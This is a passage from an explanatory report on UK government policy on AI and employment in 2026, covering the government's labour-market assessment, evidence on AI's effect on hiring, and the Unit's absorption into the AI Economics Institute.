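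Clancy said that workers could benefit from AI if they had a real say in its introduction, which is also Gilbert's position. He worried that firms might cut junior and graduate jobs to save money and later be short of experienced staff.

According to IFOW, it also co-hosted expert roundtables with senior DSIT officials while the Unit's work was developing. Oliver Nash, one of IFOW's associate directors, had previously been the department's head of innovation and skills.

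### What the government knew in January 2026

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) came out on the day of the announcement. It does not credit Gilbert or the panel. The evidence it reviews is from 2025 and earlier, so that evidence predates the AI systems that firms were using by the end of 2026.

The government judged that AI was improving rapidly at coding, cybersecurity and research. The length of task that AI agents could complete on their own in such fields had been doubling about every seven months. The government was unsure whether AI would improve as quickly in other fields.

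About 70% of UK workers were in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60% in the United States. AI was more likely to assist than replace roughly half of these UK workers, who might include surgeons, often because people would want a human to remain responsible. The other half were at greater risk of losing tasks to AI. The government warned that researchers had not extensively tested such exposure scores against what later happened to jobs. Gilbert had raised a similar objection in *Reframing Automation*.

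The evidence on productivity was strongest for individual occupations. In experiments, AI had sped up writing by 59% and consulting by 25%, but these tasks were often more clearly defined than real work. More than half of the firms using AI estimated that their productivity had risen, but there was little robust evidence that adopting AI made whole firms more productive.

The government found that only about one in five firms used AI or planned to. Hayton and colleagues found far higher adoption rates in their survey of firms for the Pissarides Review, partly because they left out the smallest firms. But even among firms with at least 250 employees, the government's figure was only 36%. The wording of the questions probably matters more, because Hayton and colleagues did not ask about AI alone.

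#### Was AI reducing hiring?

The government could not tell whether AI was replacing junior staff. Between 2022 and 2025, UK job adverts fell by 38% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 21% in the least exposed. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. Both declines would be expected if AI were replacing junior staff.

They are also what one might expect from higher interest rates. Central banks began raising rates in early 2022, before the public had access to generative AI tools, and this hit technology, finance and professional services especially hard. These industries employ many of the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. If a software company stopped hiring because it could no longer borrow cheaply, the fall in its job adverts would still look like an effect of AI. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for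 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

Other studies had found little effect. Researchers in Denmark with detailed data on workers and workplaces found that adopting AI made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for heavy daily users. An American study found that the mix of occupations was shifting no faster than in earlier periods of technological change.

The government listed several things it did not yet know:

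- whether adopting AI was causing changes in employment or earnings
- which occupations and groups of people were most at risk or had most to gain
- how many new jobs would offset the losses
- how quickly workers could move into new or altered roles
- how the tasks within each occupation were changing

Answering the question about cause would require data on which firms had adopted AI and when, similar to the official data Gilbert and Thomas asked for in 2021.

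The Unit planned to track AI's capabilities and adoption, changes in jobs, differences between groups and regions, the wider economy and the creation of new roles. Its examples of possible measures, which the government called illustrative, included job adverts, wages and the tasks within a role. They left out much of what IFOW means by good work, including workers' control over their pace, their sense of dignity and their ability to challenge a decision.

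### After the Unit

The Unit was independent for less than five months. On 8 June the government announced that the new AI Economics Institute, a joint research body of the Treasury and DSIT, would incorporate it. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Economics, became chair. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the new institute would keep the Unit's work programme, contact with unions and businesses, and access to LinkedIn data. More than 20 large companies had also agreed to share data on how they use AI at work.

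It is unclear what happened to Gilbert's panel. The government promised the new institute an advisory board with members from academia, business and labour market institutions, to be announced later, but did not mention the January panel. There appears to be no public record of the panel's meetings or advice, or of a decision to close it. IFOW mentioned Gilbert's appointment again in July but did not say whether the panel was still active.

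Johnson's AI Economics Institute does not set policy. Its prospectus commits it to studying how firms use AI, including how AI changes workers' tasks and wages, and the conditions for "pro-worker AI". That should help with the lack of data from firms that Gilbert had complained about. But the research questions do not mention monitoring workers or using algorithms to set their pay, so Gilbert's main subjects may get little attention unless the institute interprets "pro-worker" broadly.

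The government appointed a minister for AI who attends Cabinet and a minister for the future of work in July. IFOW presents these changes, along with the Unit and the new institute, as steps towards what the Pissarides Review recommended. They do resemble the Review's recommendations, and IFOW had access to the officials involved. But AI's rapid progress gave the government its own reasons to act, so the Review's influence is hard to judge. The Review also recommended a unit at the centre of government, whereas the government first put it in a single department. Bringing in the Treasury moved the Unit closer to that recommendation.

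According to the UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), Andrew Western, a work and pensions minister, told MPs on 16 November that the new institute had received £23 million in the 2026 Budget. He also said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". Ten months earlier, the government had said it lacked the data to separate AI's effects from those of the wider economy. Unless that has changed, the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance about jobs, and it does not show whether the remaining jobs have got better or worse.
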